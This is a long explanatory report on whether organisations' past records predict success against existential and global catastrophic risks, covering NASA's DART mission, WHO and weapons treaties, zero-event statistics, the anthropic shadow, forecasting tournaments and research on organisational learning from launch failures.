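# Which organisational track records predict success in managing existential risk

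## The question and the terms it needs

Organisations that might reduce the risk of a worldwide catastrophe include space agencies, health bodies, treaty secretariats, research laboratories and private foundations. None of them has a long history of preventing such catastrophes, because events of that size are rare and the worst can happen only once. Governments and donors therefore judge these organisations by their track records in other work. A track record here means the observed results of past work by a person, an organisation or a type of institution. Whether such records predict success against the largest risks is an open question, but people have to act before it is settled.

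Asteroids are the simplest case. In September 2022 NASA, the US space agency, deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit (Greenwood, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, 2026). If astronomers found an object heading for Earth, NASA would be an obvious choice to deflect it. But *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) describes two expert groups that work alongside the United Nations committee on outer space, one on warnings and one on planning deflection missions. Neither group flies spacecraft, but this arrangement gives far more countries a say.

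An engineered pandemic would fall partly to the World Health Organization (WHO), which has decades of experience with outbreaks. Its member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, which the WHO describes as the world's first. In November 2026, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they were still negotiating the part on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines, and hoped to finish by May 2027. The treaty that bans biological weapons had a support unit of three people when Rhodes and Kemp surveyed it, and no system for checking whether states comply.

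Oversight of a dangerous new technology is harder still to assign. In late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Nobody has done that job before, so anyone who proposes a candidate has to argue from track records in other jobs.

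### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count even if millions of people survived it. Existential risks are the most extreme global catastrophic risks, a larger class that covers any risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover.

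The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a review by Sundaram and Mani for the UN's disaster-risk office, puts the highest estimate of deaths at 100 million, about 5.4% of everyone then alive. Humanity recovered so fully that the pandemic, like the two world wars, barely shows on Bostrom's graph of world population.

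Researchers disagree about how large a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe, and their choice decides how much history there is to learn from. One early and widely used threshold was 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Later authors preferred the death of 10% of the world's population, and one group proposed 25%. COVID-19, which killed between about 7 million and 20 million people depending on the count, may pass the first threshold but falls far short of the others. Even the 1918 pandemic killed less than 10% of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani name just two events that researchers put above that level: the Black Death, and a much-contested population crash in prehistory that some link to the eruption of Mount Toba. No present-day agency existed during either, so under the stricter thresholds, existing track records cover only smaller disasters.

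People outside philosophy use "existential risk" both more narrowly and more broadly than Bostrom does. A 2022 US law, quoted by Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*, restricts the term to human extinction. An organisation that helped survivors rebuild after a collapse would therefore reduce existential risk by Bostrom's definition but not by the law's. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres listed deepening inequality as an existential threat alongside runaway AI and the climate crisis. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several rival definitions and finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to.

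### Whose record, and success at what

A track record can belong to a person, an organisation or a type of institution, and people confuse the three. If a donor funds a new laboratory because its director ran an excellent one elsewhere, the donor is relying on the director's record, since the new laboratory has none. If a government models a new inspectorate on an existing one that works well, it is relying on the record of a type of institution, and the new inspectors may have no experience of inspection.

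Circumstances can also account for a good part of somebody's record. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) sorts the influences on how well governance works into individual, organisational and societal ones. The biological weapons treaty is an example of societal influence. Its three-person support unit has no inspection results because states' attempt to negotiate an inspection system failed in the early 2000s, so the lack of results is poor evidence of how well the staff do their jobs.

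"Success" also needs a careful definition. A project can succeed by finishing on time and within budget, by meeting its stated objective, or by reducing the risk that prompted it. This report is concerned with the third sense, which evaluators can least often measure.

NASA's asteroid mission, DART, shows how much these meanings can differ. Its objective was to find out whether hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft would change the asteroid's path. Greenwood reports that the target, Dimorphos, had circled a larger asteroid about once every 11 hours and 55 minutes, and that the impact changed that time by roughly 32 minutes. The mission met its objective, and would still have met it if it had been a year late and cost twice as much. But neither asteroid posed any threat to Earth, so the impact itself did not change the chance of an asteroid striking the planet.

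DART may have reduced the chance that humanity would fail to stop some other asteroid. To stop one, astronomers have to find it early enough, governments have to agree to act and then launch in time, the spacecraft has to hit, and the push has to be large enough. DART is evidence about the last two steps. If, to use invented figures, the earlier steps all succeed 10% of the time, then raising the chance that the last two succeed from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a successful deflection from 5% to 9%. That would be a real gain, but a much smaller one than "the technique works 90% of the time" would suggest.

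Researchers cannot yet predict how a spacecraft collision would move an asteroid with a different structure from Dimorphos, because they still need to work out why the DART collision moved Dimorphos as much as it did. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in late 2026 and found one face flattened into a crater, the asteroid tumbling in its orbit, and hundreds of boulders circling nearby.

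### Five kinds of work

Most of what an organisation might do about these risks falls into five task types.

| Task type | An organisation that does it | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Building something | NASA, which built and flew DART | The thing works |
| Operating something dangerous | Électricité de France, which runs France's nuclear power stations | Years pass without a serious accident |
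| Removing a hazard | The WHO, which led the campaign that eradicated smallpox | The hazard is gone and does not return |
| Restraining other actors | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects states' chemical facilities | Others hold back, or inspectors catch them |
| Responding to an emergency | Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends medical teams into epidemics and wars | Fewer people die than would have died otherwise |

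Transfer means that performance in one task or setting carries over to another. There are good reasons to doubt that it happens between the rows of this table. One is that mistakes come to light at different speeds. NASA could measure the new orbit of Dimorphos soon after the impact, whereas a reactor operator can run a plant badly for decades and, through luck, have no accident. Another is that some tasks involve an opponent who adapts, against whom skill at solving hard technical problems is of limited use. An asteroid does not hide, and the smallpox virus did not hide deliberately, but a government with a secret stock of nerve agent will move it before the inspectors arrive.

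Authority differs too. NASA needed no foreign government's permission to hit Dimorphos, but weapons inspectors work under a treaty that states are free not to join, so much of their success depends on bargaining that took place before they were hired. A single organisation can also have quite different records in different rows. The WHO both responds to outbreaks and works to eradicate diseases, and the smallpox campaign, which took many years of searching, is weak evidence of what it would do in the first week of a new epidemic.

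An organisation that hires well, keeps honest accounts and admits its errors probably does so whatever the task. The dispute is over how much of an organisation's success comes from this general competence and how much from knowing the particular job. Real assignments make this harder to settle because they mix types of task. Deflecting an asteroid would involve building a spacecraft, removing a hazard and, quite possibly, restraining a government that wanted to push the asteroid the other way. Oversight of a dangerous technology is mostly restraint, so an inspectorate's record should count for more there than a builder's.

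### Features that predict success and features that cause it

An institutional feature is a property of an organisation that could be copied, such as its funding rule, voting rule, autonomy or power to inspect. Much of the argument about past institutions concerns features because a government designing a new body can copy them, but cannot copy an organisation's history, such as NASA's.

A feature can predict success without causing it. It predicts success if organisations that have it succeed more often than those that lack it, and it causes success if adding it to an organisation would make that organisation do better.

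The two weapons treaties illustrate the difference. Rhodes and Kemp put the staff of the chemical weapons body at around 500 and its annual budget at about €70 million, with inspections as one of its core roles; the biological treaty had three staff and no inspections. If the chemical ban turned out to hold better, inspections might not be the reason. Biological laboratories use much the same equipment, materials and research for peaceful purposes as for weapons, which makes cheating easier and an inspection system harder to design and agree on. The difficulty of the problem could explain both the lack of inspections and the poorer result.

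A made-up example shows how large the illusion can be. States face twenty problems, ten easy and ten hard, and solve 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones whether or not they appoint inspectors. States agree on inspectors more readily when a problem is easy, so they appoint them for eight of the easy problems and two of the hard ones. The expected success rate is then 68% with inspectors and 32% without, even though adding inspectors to the remaining problems would bring no benefit. Cause can also run backwards, since an organisation that succeeds tends to attract money and freedom, which a later observer may mistake for the reasons it succeeded.

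How much the difference between prediction and cause matters depends on the decision. A donor choosing among existing organisations can rely on prediction, at least until applicants learn what the donor looks for and adopt it for show. A government designing a new organisation needs to know what causes success. So does anyone who argues as Guterres did before the Security Council in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", and that AI should meet the same standard. This causal claim may well be right, but the good reputation of those industries does not establish it. One would also have to know how they would have fared with less accountability, and whether the same measures would work on a technology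 that differs from all of them.

### Who asks, and what they have to go on

In February 2014 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a short investigation of the field based mainly on conversations with two researchers. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it lacked a strong understanding of "the track record of existing organizations in this field". There was little record to study, because few organisations worked on such risks in general. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

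Governments have so far put more effort into measuring the hazards than into comparing the bodies that might deal with them. A 2022 US law ordered an expert assessment. The resulting report, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and estimates their likelihood and consequences where possible. A government with all of these estimates would still have to decide which body to put in charge.

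Academic researchers have come closer to the question, though direct studies remain scarce. Rhodes and Kemp found only a handful of studies that asked whether international law or the UN was fit for risks of this size. Their own survey shows which bodies cover which hazards and where the gaps are. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and the private sector. Many interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would cope, and a UN official who worked on health security told them that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Such interviews are useful evidence of what insiders believe about performance, but they do not measure it. *The International Risk Governance Council*, a 2025 history of a foundation that worked on emerging risks from 2003 to 2023, offers six short case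 histories and brief observations on the foundation's impact.

Because there is so little direct evidence, any answer has to draw on research in other fields, such as large construction projects, foreign aid, treaties, disease campaigns and industrial accidents. Relying on other fields is awkward, as Sundaram and Mani found when they tried to work out who would be responsible for managing a global catastrophe. They had no past cases to study, and smaller disasters were the only guide.

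## What a record without a catastrophe can show

A record without a catastrophe usually proves less than people expect, and statisticians have a standard way to work out how much it proves. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which can seem like strong evidence that the people in charge of these weapons know how to avoid a nuclear war. A laboratory or reactor operator with no accidents on its record can make a similar case for itself.

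### The rule of three

Surgeons face this problem on a small scale when they report a series of keyhole operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula for such cases, now known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The approximation is good when n is above 30.

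If an accident has probability p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For eighty years, the limit is 3.7% (the approximation 3/n gives 3.75%). Eighty years without an accident therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk of 3.7%, which would produce an accident about once every 27 years on average.

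This limit is not an estimate of the risk. Drug companies have to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. A laboratory that has been open for five years gets an upper limit of 45%, however safe it is. Ranking organisations with clean records by this limit would rank them by age. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule for comparisons, and adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

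A better way to compare organisations is to ask how likely each would be to produce the record it has. Suppose one has a true yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1% and another has a risk of 1%. The safer one has about a 92% chance of eighty years without a catastrophe, and the other still has about a 45% chance. Eighty clean years therefore favour the safer organisation by only about two to one. An evaluator who began at even odds would end up 67% confident of dealing with the safer one. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about 330 clean years.

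A single accident in those eighty years would have been much more informative than none. The riskier organisation is about five times as likely as the safer one to have exactly one accident in that time.

Pooling the records of fifty organisations, each with eighty years without a catastrophe, gives 4,000 organisation-years and lowers the upper limit on the risk to 0.075% a year. But the pooled record describes a type of institution, and it applies to each member only if they all run similar risks. The risk also has to stay the same over time, which is hard to believe for nuclear weapons, given how much the weapons, the leaders and the number of nuclear states have changed since 1945.

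### Choosing a reference class

A clean record carries so little information that any estimate of the risk depends heavily on what the evaluator believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. The new one had caused none in 167, so the rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback instead started from the old agent's rate, with a generous allowance for error, and updated on the 167 patients. This gave a 0.022% chance that the next patient would react. Starting from no information is risky, because statisticians have several standard ways to represent ignorance and these give very different results when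 nothing has happened yet. With ten cases and no events, the upper limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%.

The natural starting point for estimating an organisation's risk is a base rate from a reference class, meaning a group of comparable past cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator thinks laboratories of a certain kind have one serious accident per 100 years, and gives this belief as much weight as 100 years of observation. After a laboratory has run for 80 years without a serious accident, the evaluator would put its yearly risk at 1 in 180. A colleague who prefers a class with one accident per 1,000 years, and gives that belief the weight of 1,000 years of observation, would put it at 1 in 1,080. Their estimates differ sixfold because they chose different reference classes, even though they agree on the laboratory's record.

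No formula picks the right reference class. One could group a mission to deflect an asteroid with all NASA missions, with first attempts at anything, or with spacecraft built in a hurry, and these groups probably have quite different success rates. Narrow classes resemble the new case more closely but contain few examples. Forecasters of construction costs face the same choice, but they can check theirs against many finished projects. For existential risk, the best one can do is try several classes and see whether the decision changes.

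Choosing a pessimistic figure for a test's reliability, to be on the safe side, can make people underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had already produced about 13,000 correct negatives. If her parents had taken the rule of three's upper limit as the rate of false alarms, they would have put the chance that Casey was ill at 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues, using their best estimate of that rate, got 5.3%. Similarly, if an asteroid-warning group had never raised a false alarm, a government that assumed the worst about its reliability could discount its first real warning.

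### Good results and good luck

Most organisations have a mixed record from ordinary work, and luck makes such records hard to interpret. An organisation whose true success rate is 70% will succeed in at least nine projects out of ten about 15% of the time. Since ordinary organisations are common and excellent ones rare, many of those with nine or more successes are ordinary ones that had a good run. Their later results will tend to be worse even if nobody has become complacent, an effect known as regression to the mean.

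The correction pulls the observed rate back towards the average:

prediction = mean + r × (observed − mean)

Here r is the share of the variation in records that comes from real differences between organisations:

r = variance between organisations / (variance between organisations + noise variance / n)

A hypothetical organisation has succeeded in 90% of its ten projects, in a field where the base rate is 70%. True success rates in the field have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the variance between organisations is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The noise variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for a single project and 0.021 for the average of ten. The weight on the organisation's own record, r, is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.021), or about 0.32, and its eleventh project has a predicted chance of success of 70 + 0.32 × 20, or about 76%.

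That prediction assumes the organisation will do more of the same work. If the donor wants it to do something new, the predicted advantage shrinks again. If the correlation between organisations' true ability at the old task and at the new one is 0.3, only 0.3 of the roughly 6-point advantage remains. The prediction falls to about 72%, which is about 2 points above average, for an organisation that had looked 20 points above average.

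The calculation assumes that the ten projects were equally hard and did not share causes of failure. It also assumes that the old and new tasks have the same base rate and spread of ability, and that ability at one is linearly related to ability at the other. The base rate for a task nobody has attempted is unknown. The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and measuring it for existential risk would require a record of results that does not exist.

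If the organisation in the example had kept up its 90% over 100 projects instead of ten, the prediction for the new task would rise only to 75%, and even an endless record could not lift it above 76%. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 would bring it to 74% with the original ten projects. Choosing a candidate whose past work closely resembles the new job therefore raises the prediction nearly as much as choosing one whose record is ten times as long.

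### The anthropic shadow

Humanity has a far longer clean record than any organisation. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which by the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 1 in 67,000 a year on the natural risk of extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that such reasoning makes the world look safer than it is. Observers can only exist in a history without extinction, so they would see a clean record whether the risk was high or low. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could be alive to observe.

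The simplest model that Ćirković and colleagues use has one possible disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. The chance of an eruption followed by survival is 5%, and the chance of no eruption is 50%, so only 5 in every 55 survivors, or about 9%, will find an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier, and they conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

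*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) agrees that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but argues that their survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and that the two effects cancel. As an invented example, suppose history consists of eleven periods with one eruption, which humanity survived, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 50% or 9%. Among survivors, a history with just one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 50%, which is the anthropic shadow effect. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 9%. Together, these favour 9% by about seventy to one, which matches the historical rate of one eruption in eleven periods.

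Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that survival should not count as evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. In response, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a planet that faces no risk of extinction. She would have existed whatever happened here, so she can treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same geological records knows everything relevant that she knows, and should agree with her. Survivorship bias is a problem when a researcher seeks out hundred-year-olds to study their diet, because the researcher would have found some however unhealthy the diet was. If the researcher had picked the same people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence that the diet was healthy.

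Thomas rejects the anthropic shadow, but expects one premise of the argument to be especially controversial. The premise is that people should match their confidence to the known chances, even when the outcome affects how many observers ever exist. Philosophers who study such cases disagree about it.

The dispute matters a good deal for natural hazards. Physicists have argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with greater energy for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues think this argument gives no reassurance, whereas on Thomas's view survival for that long is real evidence of safety. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which accepts the anthropic shadow, goes further and infers that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could set it off.

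The disagreement over the anthropic shadow matters much less for judging organisations. The shadow hides only events that leave no observers, and a pandemic like that of 1918 would leave plenty of people to record it. Even for an accident that would kill everyone, the disagreement is only over whether eighty years without one should count two to one in an organisation's favour, as in the earlier comparison, or not at all.

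### Smaller disasters and near misses

Smaller disasters happen often enough to count, but Ćirković and colleagues found that extrapolating from them to larger ones is difficult even for asteroid impacts. It is unclear at what size the extrapolation should start, and long-run averages mislead if the population of asteroids changes over time.

Organisations pose a further problem, because their small and large accidents may have different causes. Suppose a laboratory has 200 minor spills a year and one spill in 20,000 would start an epidemic, so the yearly risk is 1%. Halving the number of spills halves that risk only if the dangerous fraction stays the same. If all the improvement came in rooms where nobody handles dangerous pathogens, the risk is still 1%. A record on small accidents is good evidence about large ones to the extent that the same failures cause both.

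Counting near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not, adds little to what a clean record shows. Suppose an organisation had ten near misses in eighty years and no disasters. By the exact form of the rule of three, the chance that the next near miss ends in disaster could still be as high as 26%. At one near miss every eight years, the yearly risk could be as high as about 3.2%, only slightly below the 3.7% upper limit from the clean record alone.

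Near misses are valuable when investigators can work out how close each one came to disaster. If two independent safeguards were still in place every time, and each fails one time in ten, the chance of disaster per near miss is 1% and the yearly risk is about 0.13%. That figure holds only if the safeguards are independent, and those that share a power supply or a tired operator are not. The number of near misses is also hard to interpret, because an organisation that encourages staff to report them will appear to have more. Experiments also suggest that managers often mistake a lucky escape for a success.

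### Forecasting skill

An organisation that works on existential risk has to judge which dangers are serious, so a record of good judgement might partly substitute for a record of prevented catastrophes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to test this. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. They forecast both near-term events and catastrophes as far ahead as 2100, and could earn money by persuading one another.

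According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on long-range questions, where the result was less likely to embarrass them.

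These medians measure expert opinion only roughly. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often concerned about extinction. The wording of questions may matter too. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents gave odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees, commenting on the announcement, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, but the tournament had not tested this.

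The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasters' estimates of the various long-term risks with their short-run accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so knowing who had forecast well did not help in choosing between the estimates of 6% and 1%.

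This was a weak check, though, because thirty-eight questions leave plenty of room for luck, and the experts and superforecasters were so close in accuracy that it is hard to learn anything from the difference. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A clean record is hard to interpret for the same reason, since somebody who always predicts no catastrophe can look excellent for decades. A larger group of questions resolves in 2030 and should allow a better test.

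Forecasting skill did not even carry over reliably between subjects. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. The experts did worse on the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with a further 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, even though superforecasters had the best record on geopolitical events.

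The same question now arises for AI systems that make forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) introduced a dashboard on which a group of models estimates the probability of catastrophes. Researchers do not yet know how the systems' success "decays", in Alexander's word, on other kinds of questions.

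## Whether organisations get better with experience

An organisation's average success rate predicts its next project well only if its ability stays the same. If organisations improve with practice, recent projects should count for more than old ones, and an organisation that has done the job many times should do better than its past average. If they forget, or grow complacent after a run of successes, a long record could make them look better than they now are.

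Economists have long assumed that practice helps. In an influential 1962 paper, quoted in Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011), Kenneth Arrow argued that learning comes from experience, but that repeating essentially the same problem brings "sharply diminishing returns". Much of the later research measured costs. For catastrophic risk, it matters more whether organisations learn to fail less often, which has been harder to establish.

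### Lessons from failed launches

Rocket launches are well suited to studying whether organisations improve with experience because failures are fairly common, hard to hide and easy to tell from successes. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) covers launches from Sputnik in October 1957 to March 2004. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), a blog post with long extracts from the paper, counts 443 failures in 4,663 launches by 36 organisations in nine countries. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* gives 426 failures. Both counts put the failure rate between 9% and 10%.

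For each launch, Madsen and Desai estimated the chance of failure from the organisation's number of earlier successes and its number of earlier failures. The chance fell as earlier failures accumulated, while extra successes had no effect that they could distinguish from zero. Organisations learned more from large failures than from small ones. They also retained knowledge from failures longer, keeping 89% of it after a year, against 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, after three years they would keep about 70% of what they learned from a failure, but only 4% of what they learned from a success.

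Organisations also learned from one another's failures, though not reliably. The Space Review describes how the third launch of SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed when leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second shortly after they separated. About 40 years earlier, an Atlas rocket had caught up with its payload in much the same way, and a Thor rocket had hit and destroyed its payload.

These findings are not a reason for donors to prefer organisations that fail. According to strategy+business, organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than organisations that had not, but Madsen and Desai reject that reading in a passage reproduced by Winnipeg Agilist. They compared each organisation with its own earlier performance. Suppose one launch company cuts its failure rate from 20% to 15% after an accident, while another stays at 5% throughout. The first company has learned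 more, but anyone launching a valuable satellite should still choose the second.

Madsen and Desai think that failure makes managers search for causes and that success does not. NASA barely looked into a loss of foam on a successful space shuttle flight, but investigated exhaustively after a similar loss of foam led to the destruction of Columbia. If they are right, existential risk is a bad field for learning, because organisations would learn the most from failures that must never happen. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead. This is sensible, but according to strategy+business, the launch research also found that organisations are poor at learning from them.

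Organisations may also need time to absorb a failure. *Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022), which used launch data extended to 2017, found that a faster pace generally helped organisations to learn, but a slower one worked better after a recent failure and for new or complex tasks. If an agency's first mission to an asteroid missed and it had to send several more in quick succession, it would be working in poor conditions for learning.

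### Learning in random data

The standard way of measuring learning from failure can give a positive result even when nobody has learned anything. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, noticed that statistical studies mostly found such learning, while researchers who watched people at work rarely did. They quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. The executives usually answered 2% to 5%, but admitted that people got the blame for 70% to 90%, which gives staff good reason not to report their failures.

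Bennett and Snyder suspected that the statistics were at fault. Studies like Madsen and Desai's use some version of this equation:

failure(t) = α + β × (successes before t) + γ × (failures before t) + error(t)

Here failure(t) is 1 if attempt t fails and 0 if it succeeds. If γ is negative, each past failure is associated with a lower risk of failing now, which researchers interpret as learning from failure. If β is positive, each past success is associated with a higher risk, which suggests that success makes organisations complacent.

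To test the equation, Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. Their worked example contained six failures. Since the risk never changed, β and γ should both have been close to zero. Instead, each past failure appeared to cut the risk by 3.1 percentage points, three times the actual risk, and every hundred successes appeared to raise it by 1.4 points. Both results were statistically significant.

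Part of the explanation is what Bennett and Snyder call the induced slope. If we divide the record into stretches that each end with a failure, the number of past failures stays the same within a stretch while the number of past successes rises by one with each attempt. The failure comes when the number of successes is highest, so a straight line fitted to the stretch must slope upwards, and success appears to increase the risk of failure. (Only the last stretch can be flat, if the record stops before another failure.) But the average risk is not really rising, so γ must be negative to bring the estimated risk back down after each failure. This happens in any record, whatever caused the failures.

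The unit root problem then makes the results look far more significant than they are. Past successes and past failures add up to the number of past attempts. If p is the true failure rate, then before attempt t:

failures = p(t − 1) + z

successes = (1 − p)(t − 1) − z

where z is the running total of bad luck. Putting these into the equation leaves a steady trend over time plus (γ − β)z. The coefficient on z is exactly what researchers want to know, the difference between learning from failure and learning from success. But z is a random walk: each piece of luck stays in the total for ever. Ordinary significance tests assume that the effect of old shocks dies away. When Bennett and Snyder repeated their simulation 1,000 times, results that should occur by chance 5% of the time occurred closer to half the time. Larger samples did not help. Nor did replacing one of the counts with the organisation's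 age or its total number of attempts.

They then studied all of the roughly 111,700 liver transplants performed in the United States from 1989 to 2011, counting a death within a day as a failure. They applied the standard equation to the 41,704 transplants at centres that had opened in 1989 or later. Each earlier death appeared to lower the next patient's risk by 0.17 percentage points, which looks like learning. But when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent benefit was about twice as large, at 0.35 points.

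The method they recommend instead counts only failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. In simulations, its estimates averaged zero when there was no learning, and it recovered a one-point improvement for each recent failure when they built one in. On the full set of real transplants, it showed no sign of learning. After a patient died within a day of a transplant, the risk of another such death at the same centre's next transplant was 0.74 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of about 1.1%. The estimate is imprecise, and the risk after such a death could be anywhere from 1% to 2.5%. Deaths in earlier operations made no clear difference. Perhaps the conditions that contribute to one death, such as a shortage of experienced staff, often last until the next operation.

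Bennett and Snyder say that their results do not show that organisations fail to learn from failure. Nor do the results necessarily refute the earlier studies, whose extra controls may have weakened both problems. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun Madsen and Desai's analysis. The estimates of how fast knowledge fades may be less exposed to the unit root problem, because early luck has less effect on a total that shrinks every year. The equation also does not determine every result, since Staats and Gino used a similar one on individual heart surgeons in 2013 and found almost the opposite, that surgeons learned from their own successes.

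The transplant test could also have missed slow learning. Bennett and Snyder looked back no further than the ten previous operations, which cover only about three months because transplants at a centre took place about nine days apart on average. An inquiry may take longer than that. A launch failure, by contrast, often grounds a rocket until engineers have found the cause. The transplant results therefore don't rule out that launch organisations learn more from failure than from success, though this remains unproven.

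### Recent practice and forgetting

There is better evidence that practice of any kind helps. In *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) examined 1,934 government launches around the world between 1985 and 2024, leaving out each rocket family's first year. They measured experience as the number of launches of the same family, successful or not, in the previous two years. Doubling that number was associated with a success rate about 1.3 percentage points higher, or about a third fewer failures, since fewer than 4% of the launches failed. For 122 launches of two American rockets, Atlas V and Delta IV, their model predicts 3.7 failures at the rockets' actual level of experience and 2.6 at double that level.

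This measure largely avoids the problems that Bennett and Snyder found, because it covers a fixed period and does not compare successes with failures. For the same reason, it cannot show whether organisations learn more from successes or from failures. Su and colleagues worried that governments might give the hardest missions to unfamiliar rockets, but they got similar results when they also modelled the choice of rocket. Reverse causation is harder to rule out, because operators launch a rocket more often while it is working well and may ground it after a failure.

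If practice does cause reliability, organisations that rarely perform their most important task are at a disadvantage. By the two-year measure, NASA has no recent practice at deflecting asteroids, because its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos in 2022.

Su and colleagues chose a short period because they expected experience to fade. The best-known evidence for this comes from the L-1011, an airliner Lockheed built from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. In 2000 the economist Lanier Benkard argued that Lockheed lost know-how when production slowed, so later aircraft needed more labour than they otherwise would have.

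Three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, disagreed, in work that Clement describes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked for McDonnell Douglas and knew what happened on its MD-80 line when output fell. The three studied strikes on the MD-80 and L-1011 lines and found that costs rose slightly around each strike, then quickly returned to normal, which makes large-scale forgetting unlikely. They also built a cost model that included strikes, parts shortages, and the practice of taking parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. It explained the MD-80's costs without any forgetting. For the L-1011, they had no direct data on parts and used a substitute, which reduced forgetting to "a much smaller role".

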